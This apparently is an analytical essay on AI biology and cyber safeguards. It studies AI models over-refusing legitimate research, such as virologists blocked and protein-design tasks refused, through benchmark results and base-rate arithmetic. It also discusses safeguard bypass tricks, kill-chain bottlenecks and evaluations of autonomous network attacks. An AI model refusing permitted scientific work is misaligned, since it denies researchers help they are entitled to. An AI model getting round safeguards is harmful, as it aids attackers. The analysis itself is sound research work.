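An 85% reduction in fallbacks could mean almost no change for working biologists. Suppose that at the launch, 850 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks came from patients, pupils and curious people, and 150 came from researchers. An update that eliminated all the fallbacks in the first group and none in the second would reduce the total by 85%. The real split is unknown, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't break the figure down by type of user or give the number of fallbacks before and after.

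The announcement also doesn't give the rate of missed dangerous requests, which is the more serious omission. If the old filter missed 1% of them and the new one misses 5%, an attacker who sends 200 dangerous research questions would get ten answers instead of two. Both filters would "generally trigger", and the reduction in fallbacks would look just as good. Without the miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. Anthropic may well have measured the rate and found that it hardly changed, and it may have a security reason for withholding the number.

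Anthropic counts a blocked request as a "false positive" only if the request falls outside the category it means to block. A virologist's legitimate question about her own research falls inside that category, so blocking it counts as a success for the classifier, although it is over-refusal in the ordinary sense. According to the help page, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It justifies this partly by saying that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That rate can be low even if a virologist is blocked and billed many times a day for legitimate questions.

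Little had changed for researchers by the autumn. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and the help page for both models still advises against using them for professional biology research. Anthropic offers vetted life scientists looser safeguards through a separate verification programme. Everyone else falls back to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 has no biology fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

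Scientists complain about OpenAI's filters too, even though its written policy relies more on a request's level of detail than on its topic. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reports being blocked for asking whether the acidity inside cells changes during infection. Another user says that a research task due to run overnight stopped without warning. Nobody has verified these accounts, and people who had no trouble had little reason to write. If the accounts are accurate, a scientist can lose a night's work even to a filter that its designers regard as fairly narrow.

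### A filter on a subject

The Fable episode is weak evidence against covering every stage of an attack, because Anthropic's launch filter selected requests by topic. It covered questions that belong to no stage of an attack, such as how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The complaints are good evidence that blocking a whole science has significant drawbacks, but very little evidence about the drawbacks of blocking help with plans for a biological attack.

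The episode also contains a small comparison that points the other way. Anthropic kept its older classifier for biological weapons underneath the new one, and says it has used the older one on all its recent leading models. It covers a much narrower topic, but aims to catch short exchanges, such as requests for a plan, as well as long projects. Opus 4.8 presumably ran it while answering the questions that Fable had passed on, so a safeguard that covered early stages of an attack, within a narrow topic, let through ordinary questions that the broad filter had caught. But a handful of school-level questions is an easy test, and a fair one would use the questions that virologists and toxicologists ask.

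The case does count against one form of full-chain coverage, in which a developer blocks help with ideas and plans across all of biology. Unutmaz asked about unsolved problems in cancer research, as scientists do when looking for an idea. A filter that blocked help with ideas regardless of topic would stop that question, as Anthropic's did.

Limiting the filter to hands-on work would not clearly be an improvement either. It would stop blocking the molecular designers, who do much of their work at a computer, but by Anthropic's account of the danger, it would also give well-resourced attackers the expert help they need most.

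## How well can safeguards tell dangerous requests from ordinary science?

The more often scientists ask for help with a stage of an attack for ordinary reasons, the more legitimate work a safeguard on that stage will block. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to ask how to expose a crowd to a disease, so refusing those requests blocks almost no legitimate work. Requests for help with planning are more mixed, because a developer can easily refuse an open request for an attack plan but not general questions about research.

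Safeguards that cover only hands-on work can still affect a lot of ordinary research, even though that work is only one part of the chain. Much of it, such as cell culture, is daily routine in thousands of laboratories. A doctoral student and an attacker whose experiments have both stalled will each describe what they did and ask what went wrong, so their requests can look alike. Limiting safeguards to this stage spares historians of weapons programmes and policy students, but it subjects laboratory researchers to the filter.

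### One dangerous request in a million

Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests but also blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Out of every million requests, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones and catches 0.95 malicious ones on average, or about 10,500 legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one caught. If the filter blocks only 0.1% of legitimate requests, the ratio falls to about 1,050 to one.

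These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever attackers are rare. Catching more malicious requests hardly improves the ratio of legitimate requests blocked to malicious ones caught. A filter that caught every malicious request and still blocked 1% of legitimate ones would block 10,000 legitimate requests per catch instead of 10,500. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the ratio to a tenth.

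Blocking 10,500 legitimate requests for each dangerous one caught may be reasonable. If each blocked request takes ten minutes of somebody's time, one catch uses about 1,750 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. That is worthwhile if the catch prevents a mass-casualty attack, but not if the attacker would have managed without the answer. In the earlier worked example, help with hands-on work alone raised the attacker's chance of success by 1.2 percentage points, and help with planning alone raised it by 0.225 points. If one catch is enough to deny the help, catching a planning request is therefore worth about a fifth as much as catching a hands-on one. A planning filter would be equally worthwhile only if it blocked about a fifth as many legitimate requests per catch.

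The number of legitimate requests a filter blocks depends on how many of them resemble dangerous ones, and an overall error rate hides this. Most people ask a chatbot about recipes, homework or code, and a biology filter will almost never block those requests. Suppose 2% of legitimate requests resemble what an attacker would ask at some stage, and the filter wrongly blocks half of those. It then blocks 1% of all legitimate requests. If only one in 10,000 resembles an attacker's request, a filter that wrongly blocks the same share of lookalikes blocks 0.005% of legitimate requests, or about 53 for each dangerous request it catches. A developer can therefore block far fewer legitimate requests, without improving the filter, by choosing a category that few of them resemble.

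Real classifiers have refused only a small share of harmless requests overall. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and that a newer system refused 0.05% in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one request in a million were malicious and the classifiers caught 95% of those, they would block about 4,000 and 530 harmless requests, respectively, for each malicious one caught. The newer system first checks the model's internal activity on every exchange, which uses little compute. It sends suspicious exchanges to a more capable classifier instead of refusing them, so the first check can raise many false alarms without disrupting users. But these rates are averages over all kinds of traffic. Like the session figure that Anthropic gave for Fable 5, they don't measure how often a filter blocks biologists.

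Rates this low are also hard to demonstrate in a small test. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens AI agents' plans for writing genomes before any laboratory work begins. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but that result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 1.03% for such plans. If one request in a million came from an attacker, that rate would mean nearly 11,000 legitimate requests blocked for each attacker caught. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 legitimate plans with no refusals.

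### Three benchmarks

Researchers published three benchmarks in 2026 that measure how often AI models refuse legitimate biology. They seem to give very different answers.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions that 15 specialists wrote by hand. The specialists sorted the questions into three sets by who they thought should get answers. Practically no one should get answers to the 249 questions on the most dangerous subjects. Verified scientists could get answers to another 149, on legitimate but exploitable research, but the general public should not. Models should always answer the remaining 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions that border on dangerous subjects.

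SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the two sets they were meant to refuse. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, so the paper describes over-refusal as "a minority failure mode". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rates on both the dangerous and the harmless questions, and answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones.

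Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest models' mistakes clustered near the boundary of risk, which they take as a sign that those models were not refusing biology in general. This is only partly comforting, because the questions near the boundary include ones on vaccines, diagnostic tests and the spread of epidemics, which are everyday subjects in public health. Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 of the 144 harmless questions. Sixty of the 144 are near the boundary, so if all the refusals fell there, it refused more than half of that group.

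The benchmark also gives some evidence that a developer can block dangerous requests without blocking many harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous and dual-use questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while it answered almost exactly as many harmless questions as before. By July, nearly all its refusals came from a filter outside the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar balance for Beam, a newer model, which refused 62.9% of the most dangerous questions and 67.3% of those on exploitable research, while answering only slightly fewer harmless ones than other models did.

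*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models complete tasks instead of single questions. The models acted as agents, with data files to analyse and software to run. The team adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 others that look like research but conceal a hazard, which a model can recognise only by examining the data. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, and ran each task three times.

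The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. The bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who helped create the benchmark, says in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his "daily experience is one of frustration" when using leading models for his work. The paper is from LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark.

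The safeguards seem to work backwards partly because of how the study was designed. Many routine tasks contain alarming words, and the team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid them, so a filter that reacts to words was bound to do badly. Wintermute and colleagues also point out that configurations that refused more routine tasks refused more hazardous ones too, with a correlation of 0.91, and conclude that wording triggered both. But the same correlation would appear if some developers were stricter about everything. Better evidence for the role of wording is that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%.

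*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of topic by using three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, changing only the target. The target is a harmless human protein in the first version, a protein from a risky organism in the second, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls in the third. Across all 141 prompts, the 19 models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 94.6% (Kimi K2.6).

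The results for harmless human proteins are the most relevant to over-refusal. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third of the time, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

Weidener and colleagues argue that a high refusal rate is a poor sign of safety, and they score each model by the share of high-risk tasks it refuses minus the share of harmless tasks it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.038. Anthropic's score fell from 0.667 with Opus 4.6 to 0.234 with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every high-risk task, so Opus 4.7's stricter safeguards could only add refusals of less risky tasks. Those safeguards may have caught other dangerous requests that the benchmark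 doesn't contain.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The disagreement is clearest where two benchmarks tested the same model. The table gives the share of harmless requests each model refused.

| Model | BioTIER, harmless questions | RefusalBench, harmless proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
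| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in who might plausibly be asking. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and general, like a student's, while RefusalBench contains requests for detailed protein design work. GPT-5.5 can therefore answer nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions and still refuse more than half of RefusalBench's design requests. Consistent with this, it refuses 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, which are analyses that a professional might run.

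The teams also disagree about which requests a model should answer. Both BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench include a task to design a molecule that binds to a toxin, as someone developing an antidote might do. Wintermute and colleagues class theirs as routine, so they count a refusal as hindering science, though they accept that a cautious developer might choose to refuse it. Weidener and colleagues put theirs in the high-risk group, so a refusal improves the model's score. In BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues score a refusal as correct when an ordinary user asks any of the 149 questions on exploitable research. A virologist without special access could therefore find a model with a perfect score useless for her work. Refusing her may be the right policy, but a benchmark that scores those refusals as correct can't measure how much they hinder her work.

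Small error rates also matter more in long tasks. Wintermute's and Weidener's teams both note that one refusal can stop an agent's whole task. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each step, an agent will get through a 50-step task without being wrongly blocked only about 61% of the time. At 0.1%, it will get through about 95% of the time. BioTIER's questions are single exchanges, so it can't measure this effect.

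Finally, the results depend on when and how a team runs its test. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models after a few weeks, refusal rates on dangerous and dual-use questions had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points for three of them. Weidener and colleagues reworded the general instruction that precedes each request, and refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 points for the three models they tried from companies other than Anthropic. Kimi K2.6 had the oddest results, refusing nine in ten harmless protein tasks in one benchmark but fewer than three in ten dangerous or dual-use questions in the other. The different questions alone can hardly explain that, so the teams may have accessed the model or scored its output differently.

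BioTIER is probably the better guide to what students and the public experience, and the other two are probably better for working biologists. None of the three weights its questions by how often people ask them, so none gives the false-positive rate needed for the base-rate calculation.

### No results by stage

To compare the drawbacks of concentrated and full-chain coverage, researchers would need refusal rates for dangerous and legitimate requests at each stage. None of the three benchmarks reports these rates.

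Wintermute and colleagues label their tasks by kind of threat, biosafety level, type of organism and other properties, but not by stage. Several of BioTIER's 29 high-risk themes do correspond to a stage, such as obtaining materials, producing them in quantity or choosing a target. But for security reasons, Marshall and colleagues replaced the theme names with codes in the published results, so outsiders can't sort the refusals by stage.

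The coded results show the kind of gap that xAI's old limit of one wrong answer in 20 could have hidden. The four strictest models refused about 95% of dangerous and dual-use questions overall, but they answered up to 83% of the questions in one theme. That theme accounted for over 40% of the questions that each of them wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question in the theme.

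RefusalBench breaks down refusals by type of task, which is the nearest thing to a breakdown by stage. With harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 25% to design a procedure, 34% to design a binding molecule and 84% to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer, and refusals broadly followed that ranking. But all of these tasks take place at a computer, and most belong to the design stage, so the figures show differences within one part of the attack chain. Procedures, which are closest to laboratory work, still drew fewer refusals than most of the design tasks. This is weak evidence that the safeguards weren't focused on laboratory work, since it comes from only five sets of prompts.

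Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones more often than other companies' models do. Early stages involve more conceptual questions, so Anthropic's safeguards may cover more of the early stages than its competitors' do. But conceptual questions can concern any stage, and a model could refuse one because of its topic rather than its stage.

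### A common standard

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, addresses some of these problems in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results by category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless requests and how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

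GovAI wants separate results for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. The benchmark results support this, since most of GPT-5.5's refusals came from OpenAI's filter and a test of the model alone would have missed them. GovAI also wants developers to explain how their safeguards get stricter as a model becomes more capable, and to reassess them when new findings emerge. The changes between May and July suggest they should do this often. A further proposal is to combine the results into "safeguard levels" that would indicate which kinds of attacker a product is protected against.

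A shared standard would end the confusion caused by each company choosing its own test. It would not by itself settle which stages safeguards should cover, since a category such as "toxins" can include every stage from the first idea to the release. Labelling each test question by stage would take little work, and companies could report the results to a trusted evaluator if publishing them would help attackers. Agreeing on which requests are harmless will be harder. If the standard classes a legitimate question as dangerous, blocking it does not count as a false positive, and the same is true of Anthropic's own rate. GovAI's false-positive rates will be most informative if working scientists help choose the questions and the results for scientists are reported separately from those for students.

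### Judging the purpose instead of the topic

A filter that responds only to a request's topic will treat someone who wants to neutralise a toxin much the same as someone who wants to make it stronger. The developer can only make such a filter broader or narrower. If a model could identify the purpose of each request, it could help the first person and refuse the second, and safeguards could cover every stage of an attack while blocking much less legitimate research.

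Grok 4.6 provides the best evidence so far that safeguards can tell dangerous requests from ordinary science. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that, on BioSecBench-Refusal, the model refused 59.2% of the tasks with concealed hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model tested scored above 50% on both. LatchBio, which ran the tests, says that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning, whereas other companies' models relied overwhelmingly on separate filters. Grok agreed to work on neutralising toxins but refused to redesign them.

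xAI had an obvious interest in announcing this result, although LatchBio published its own analysis the same day. The scores are also less secure than they look. With only 46 hazardous tasks, a score of 59.2% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so Grok's true rate could be below 50%. LatchBio had tested earlier versions of Grok 4.6 on the same benchmark, with worse results, and a fresh set of tasks would show better whether the improvement carries over to other work. And even at face value, Grok missed about four in ten concealed hazards and failed to complete more than a third of the legitimate tasks.

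xAI writes that it considers the risk from over-refusal "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". If that meant each mistake counted the same, no realistic filter would be worth having, since even a good one blocks hundreds of innocent requests for every malicious one it catches. xAI presumably means the total harm from each kind of mistake, which is a defensible view but depends on estimates that nobody has.

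Results from other models are less encouraging. Wintermute and colleagues also asked models to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then recognised between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were just given the task. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%, a larger increase than the gain in hazardous tasks recognised. The samples are small because OpenAI's filter blocked so many tasks before the model could judge them.

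A developer could combine the two methods by using a topic filter to pick out suspicious requests and a model to judge their purpose. Suppose the filter from the base-rate example flags 1% of legitimate requests and 95% of malicious ones, and a model as accurate as Grok 4.6 then decides which of those to refuse. Adding the model would cut the number of legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one caught from 10,500 to about 6,300, but this is a poor trade because the share of malicious requests caught would also fall, from 95% to 56%. If the model judged both kinds correctly 95% of the time, the system would block only about 550 legitimate requests for each malicious one caught, and would still catch 90% of malicious requests. The benchmark's hazards are deliberately hard to spot, so a model might do better on real requests than the first calculation suggests.

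Judging purpose is probably hardest at the early stages, where a safeguard less disruptive to legitimate research would make the most difference to the dispute. The tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal include data that a model can examine to see what the work would produce. Questions about a field's unsolved problems or the merits of two research approaches include no such data, so a model can only guess why someone is asking or wait to see what they ask next. Even an honest scientist may not yet know how they will use the answer.

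## Does the bottleneck strategy work for cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks also happen in stages, and network defenders argued about which stages to guard long before AI developers did. Cyberattacks are therefore a good test of whether the case for covering only the hardest stages holds outside biology.

### Breaking one link

The best-known list of the stages of a cyberattack comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, an American defence company. They called it a "kill chain", the US military's term for the steps of finding and striking a target. The list has seven phases, from choosing a victim to stealing or damaging its data. An intruder has to complete all seven, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain".

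Hutchins and colleagues recommended defences at every phase, rather than at just one, because they were worried about patient, well-funded groups that try again after each failure. In their example, one group attacks the same organisation three times in seven months. The defenders block the first attempt at the delivery phase and discover that it relied on a previously unknown software flaw. The group then changes its delivery method and gets past that defence, but it reuses the flaw, so a defence at a later phase can still stop it. An intruder facing defences at every phase has to change all of its methods at once.

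AI developers have less control over an attack than network defenders do. A well-configured firewall stops an intruder regardless of where their tools came from, but an AI model's refusal to help with one stage of an attack stops only the attackers who depend on the model for that stage.

### How Google DeepMind looks for bottlenecks

In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the kill chain into a four-step method for working out where AI would help attackers most (*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*).

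They began by choosing seven common types of attack as a representative set, including phishing, malware and attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They drew these from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from Google's files on past break-ins.

Next, the team looked for the phases that cost attackers the most. Ten Google security experts studied 13 damaging attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The team converted the days into dollars and counted any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

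| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Times it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and chooses targets | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Triggers it | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Sets up remote contact | 6% | 3 |
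| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data | 18% | 5 |

In the last two steps, the team chose tests for the bottleneck skills, ran the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash on them and used the results to judge how far it might lower an attacker's costs. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40% of the time, and worst at exploiting flaws, where it succeeded about 6% of the time. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

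That conclusion is now out of date, but the method is still useful because it replaces a guess about the hardest stage with an estimate that others can check. Each phase's share of the cost also limits how much AI can save an attacker in that phase. This is similar to the limit in the chain model, except that costs add up instead of multiplying. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with average costs would be 36% cheaper. If a developer blocked all help with weaponization and reconnaissance, AI could still cut the cost by up to 45% by making the other five phases free.

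Bottlenecks in this sense don't quite match the stages where an attacker is most likely to fail. The bar is only 10% of an attack's cost, so an attack with its costs spread evenly over the seven phases would have seven bottlenecks, at 14% each. The experts found 34 across the 13 attacks, or two to three per attack on average. They also assumed a skilled professional, and a novice using other people's tools would get stuck at different stages. Cost also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Gemini's best skill, staying hidden, matters most during installation and command and control, the two lowest-cost phases, but an intruder who stays hidden is more likely to succeed in the rest of the attack.

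The order of the phases matters most in choosing between the strategies. Covering only the hardest stages of a biological attack usually leaves early-stage questions unscreened, which is one reason to support that strategy. This advantage may not carry over to cyberattacks, because Google estimates that the two most common bottlenecks are the first two phases. A developer that guarded those phases would have to screen questions about companies, their staff and published software flaws, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary research.

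### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic sorts cyber requests differently, into four categories that it trains Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart. It published these categories when it restored access to the model in July 2026.

| Category | What puts a request there | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal or could do extreme harm | Writing malware, sabotaging a power grid | Block everything |
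| High-risk dual-use | It could do great harm but is daily work for security professionals | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual-use | It tends to help defence more than attack | Surveying public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | It improves security with almost no chance of abuse | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

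The categories partly follow the kill chain. Reconnaissance is mostly low-risk, breaking in and moving through a network are high-risk, and the destructive final phase is prohibited. But writing malware, which belongs to the second phase, is also prohibited, while taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. Testing the security of industrial control systems, telephone networks or payment systems is high-risk in any phase because of the damage an attacker could do.

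Vulnerability finding, the search for flaws in software, shows most clearly that Anthropic sorts by uplift rather than by stage. Looking for a flaw is high-risk if few other models could find it, and low-risk if other models or tools already can. Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified is benign.

Anthropic also distinguishes between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. It blocks the automatic generation of exploits but wants to allow much of the search for flaws, because a defender who knows about a flaw can fix it. Anthropic guards exploit writing because the benefit shifts towards the attacker at that stage, whether or not it is the harder of the two.

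In Google's cost estimates, reconnaissance was the second most common bottleneck across the 13 attacks, but Anthropic puts most of it in the low-risk category. Both judgements can be right, because researching targets may take attackers a lot of time while defenders need the same research even more. A developer that ranked requests only by how much they save attackers would block more reconnaissance than one that also counted the benefit to defenders.

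Anthropic's baseline for cyberattacks moves as other tools improve, unlike the fixed baseline it used for biology. Anthropic gives the example of a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. The trick would have been serious then, but today it would score zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

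A moving baseline is easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biology, because defenders can permanently remove a known software flaw by installing a fix, which they can't do with a pathogen. But this argument depends on people installing the fix. For an organisation running old, unmaintained software, a flaw that every model can find is more dangerous than one that only Fable can find.

### No laboratory

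Much of the work in a cyberattack is writing and running code, which AI systems can do themselves, whereas in biology a language model gives advice and a person still has to do the work. For this reason, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* distinguishes AI that helps a human attacker from AI that runs the whole attack, from reconnaissance to the final objective.

The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore much weaker. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the coding tool Claude Code can now write and run the scripts an attacker needs. Installing such a tool may still put off some people without technical skills, but a chatbot can help them install it.

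Attackers can also repeat a cyberattack easily. An attempt that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, and software can make those tries against 100 different organisations. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the difficulty of any stage. In rough calculations by Anterola and colleagues, who say their inputs are illustrative, about 73% of the extra harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from simple, high-volume attacks such as phishing and business email fraud. These attacks have few difficult stages, so a safeguard on the hardest part of a sophisticated break-in would hardly affect them. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, though Anthropic says other classifiers block some of the activities that the cyber classifiers leave out.

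If an attacker can't carry out any phase of the kill chain without a particular model, every phase is a bottleneck, and reliably refusing to help with any one of them stops the attack. The developer can then choose to block the phase where refusals do least harm to legitimate users. This is probably the best justification for sorting requests by the balance between attackers and defenders, as Anthropic does, although Anthropic doesn't present it in these terms.

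The bottleneck strategy works only as long as attackers can't get help with the blocked stage elsewhere. RAND saw one AI model build on another model's earlier progress, which saved it time and money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish. If another model can complete the blocked stage, a refusal there only delays the attacker. Blocking more stages then helps only if the alternative models are worse at some of them.

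### Does a stable bottleneck remain?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

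A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

A small improvement at each step can produce a rise like that. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would pass each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% would pass each about 98.4%. There would be no bottleneck to guard, since perfect help with any single step would raise the April version's chance of finishing only from 30% to about 31%.

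The later steps seem to have been harder, though ten runs are too few to identify which ones. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, so its seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18. If all the steps had been equally difficult, the unsuccessful runs would have averaged about 12.

Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the separate phases of a break-in, adapted from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and got an 8.4% chance of completing the chain. The result from AISI's range was 60%. They leave open why the two differ. Part of the difference must come from the test, which gives the model access to the network at the start and has nobody defending it. It may also be that when one system does everything, most phases depend on the same abilities, so a model that can do one phase can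 usually do the next. If so, the weakest-link model is the better guide, and the lowest estimate for any phase is 50%, much closer to AISI's result. The phase estimates are too rough to prove this, but the gap is a reason to be wary of judging an AI agent by testing each stage separately and multiplying the results.

For a while, the main obstacle may have been connecting the stages of an attack rather than completing any one of them. Irregular based *CyScenarioBench*, a test built around complete attack scenarios, on the observation that models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Barrett, Murray and colleagues likewise list help with strategy and with choosing the next step as a possible source of uplift. A filter organised by stage has trouble blocking that kind of help, because each stage may look harmless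 on its own.

That obstacle seems to be disappearing. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on another set of simulated networks, still found them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied a lot between runs, and they struggled with long sequences of actions after the initial break-in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

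AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results show what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The network was small and had automatic protection but no security team, and the models started from a better position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the tests don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

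The remaining bottlenecks are therefore likely to be the stages that AISI didn't fully test, which are getting into a network from outside and staying unnoticed. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives some evidence that staying unnoticed is still hard, reporting that in March 2026 the NCSC observed that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A developer following the bottleneck strategy today would put its strictest safeguards on these two stages. Anthropic already blocks both, since it prohibits help with evading detection and treats unauthorised access as high-risk.

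But a developer would have had to change that choice quickly. In June, long sequences of actions inside a network looked like a serious obstacle for AI, but by December two models were completing one such sequence every time. Anthropic and OpenAI can retrain a classifier in weeks, so they might keep up if they test often. The laboratory bottleneck in biology may be moving too, but it depends partly on how fast people learn physical skills, which doesn't change with each new model.

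### When safeguards block defenders

Over-refusal in cybersecurity can cause some of the attacks that filters are meant to prevent, because a security engineer who is refused help may leave a flaw unfixed that an attacker later uses. In biology, by contrast, over-refusal costs a virologist time, and the public may get a vaccine later.

Suppose AI would let defenders fix 80 of 100 dangerous flaws before anyone exploited them, but a filter blocks so much of their work that they fix only 60. Attackers then have 40 flaws available instead of 20, so the filter must halve the share of unfixed flaws that attackers exploit just to keep everyone as safe as before. These numbers are invented, and real defenders can often use another tool. Still, a filter on weapons biology doesn't create a comparable problem, because hardly any legitimate users in that field do work that removes the danger within days.

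Anthropic blocks a large part of what security professionals do. Its high-risk category includes penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network, and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic says these differ from crime in who does the work and with whose permission, and a classifier usually can't determine either. Anthropic also set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In its description of the categories, it doesn't say how often the blocking stops people who are defending a network.

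Blocking the search for the hardest flaws takes away defenders' head start. While no other model can find a flaw, attackers probably can't find it either, so defenders could use those months to fix it. If the search is blocked, attackers and defenders start looking for the flaw at the same time, once other models catch up. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, which makes losing the head start more serious.

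If Anthropic instead let everyone use Fable to find such flaws, attackers would get the same head start, and an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has failed to fix. Large software companies might benefit overall because they can repair their products quickly, but a hospital that takes months to install updates would be worse off, however many flaws those companies had found.

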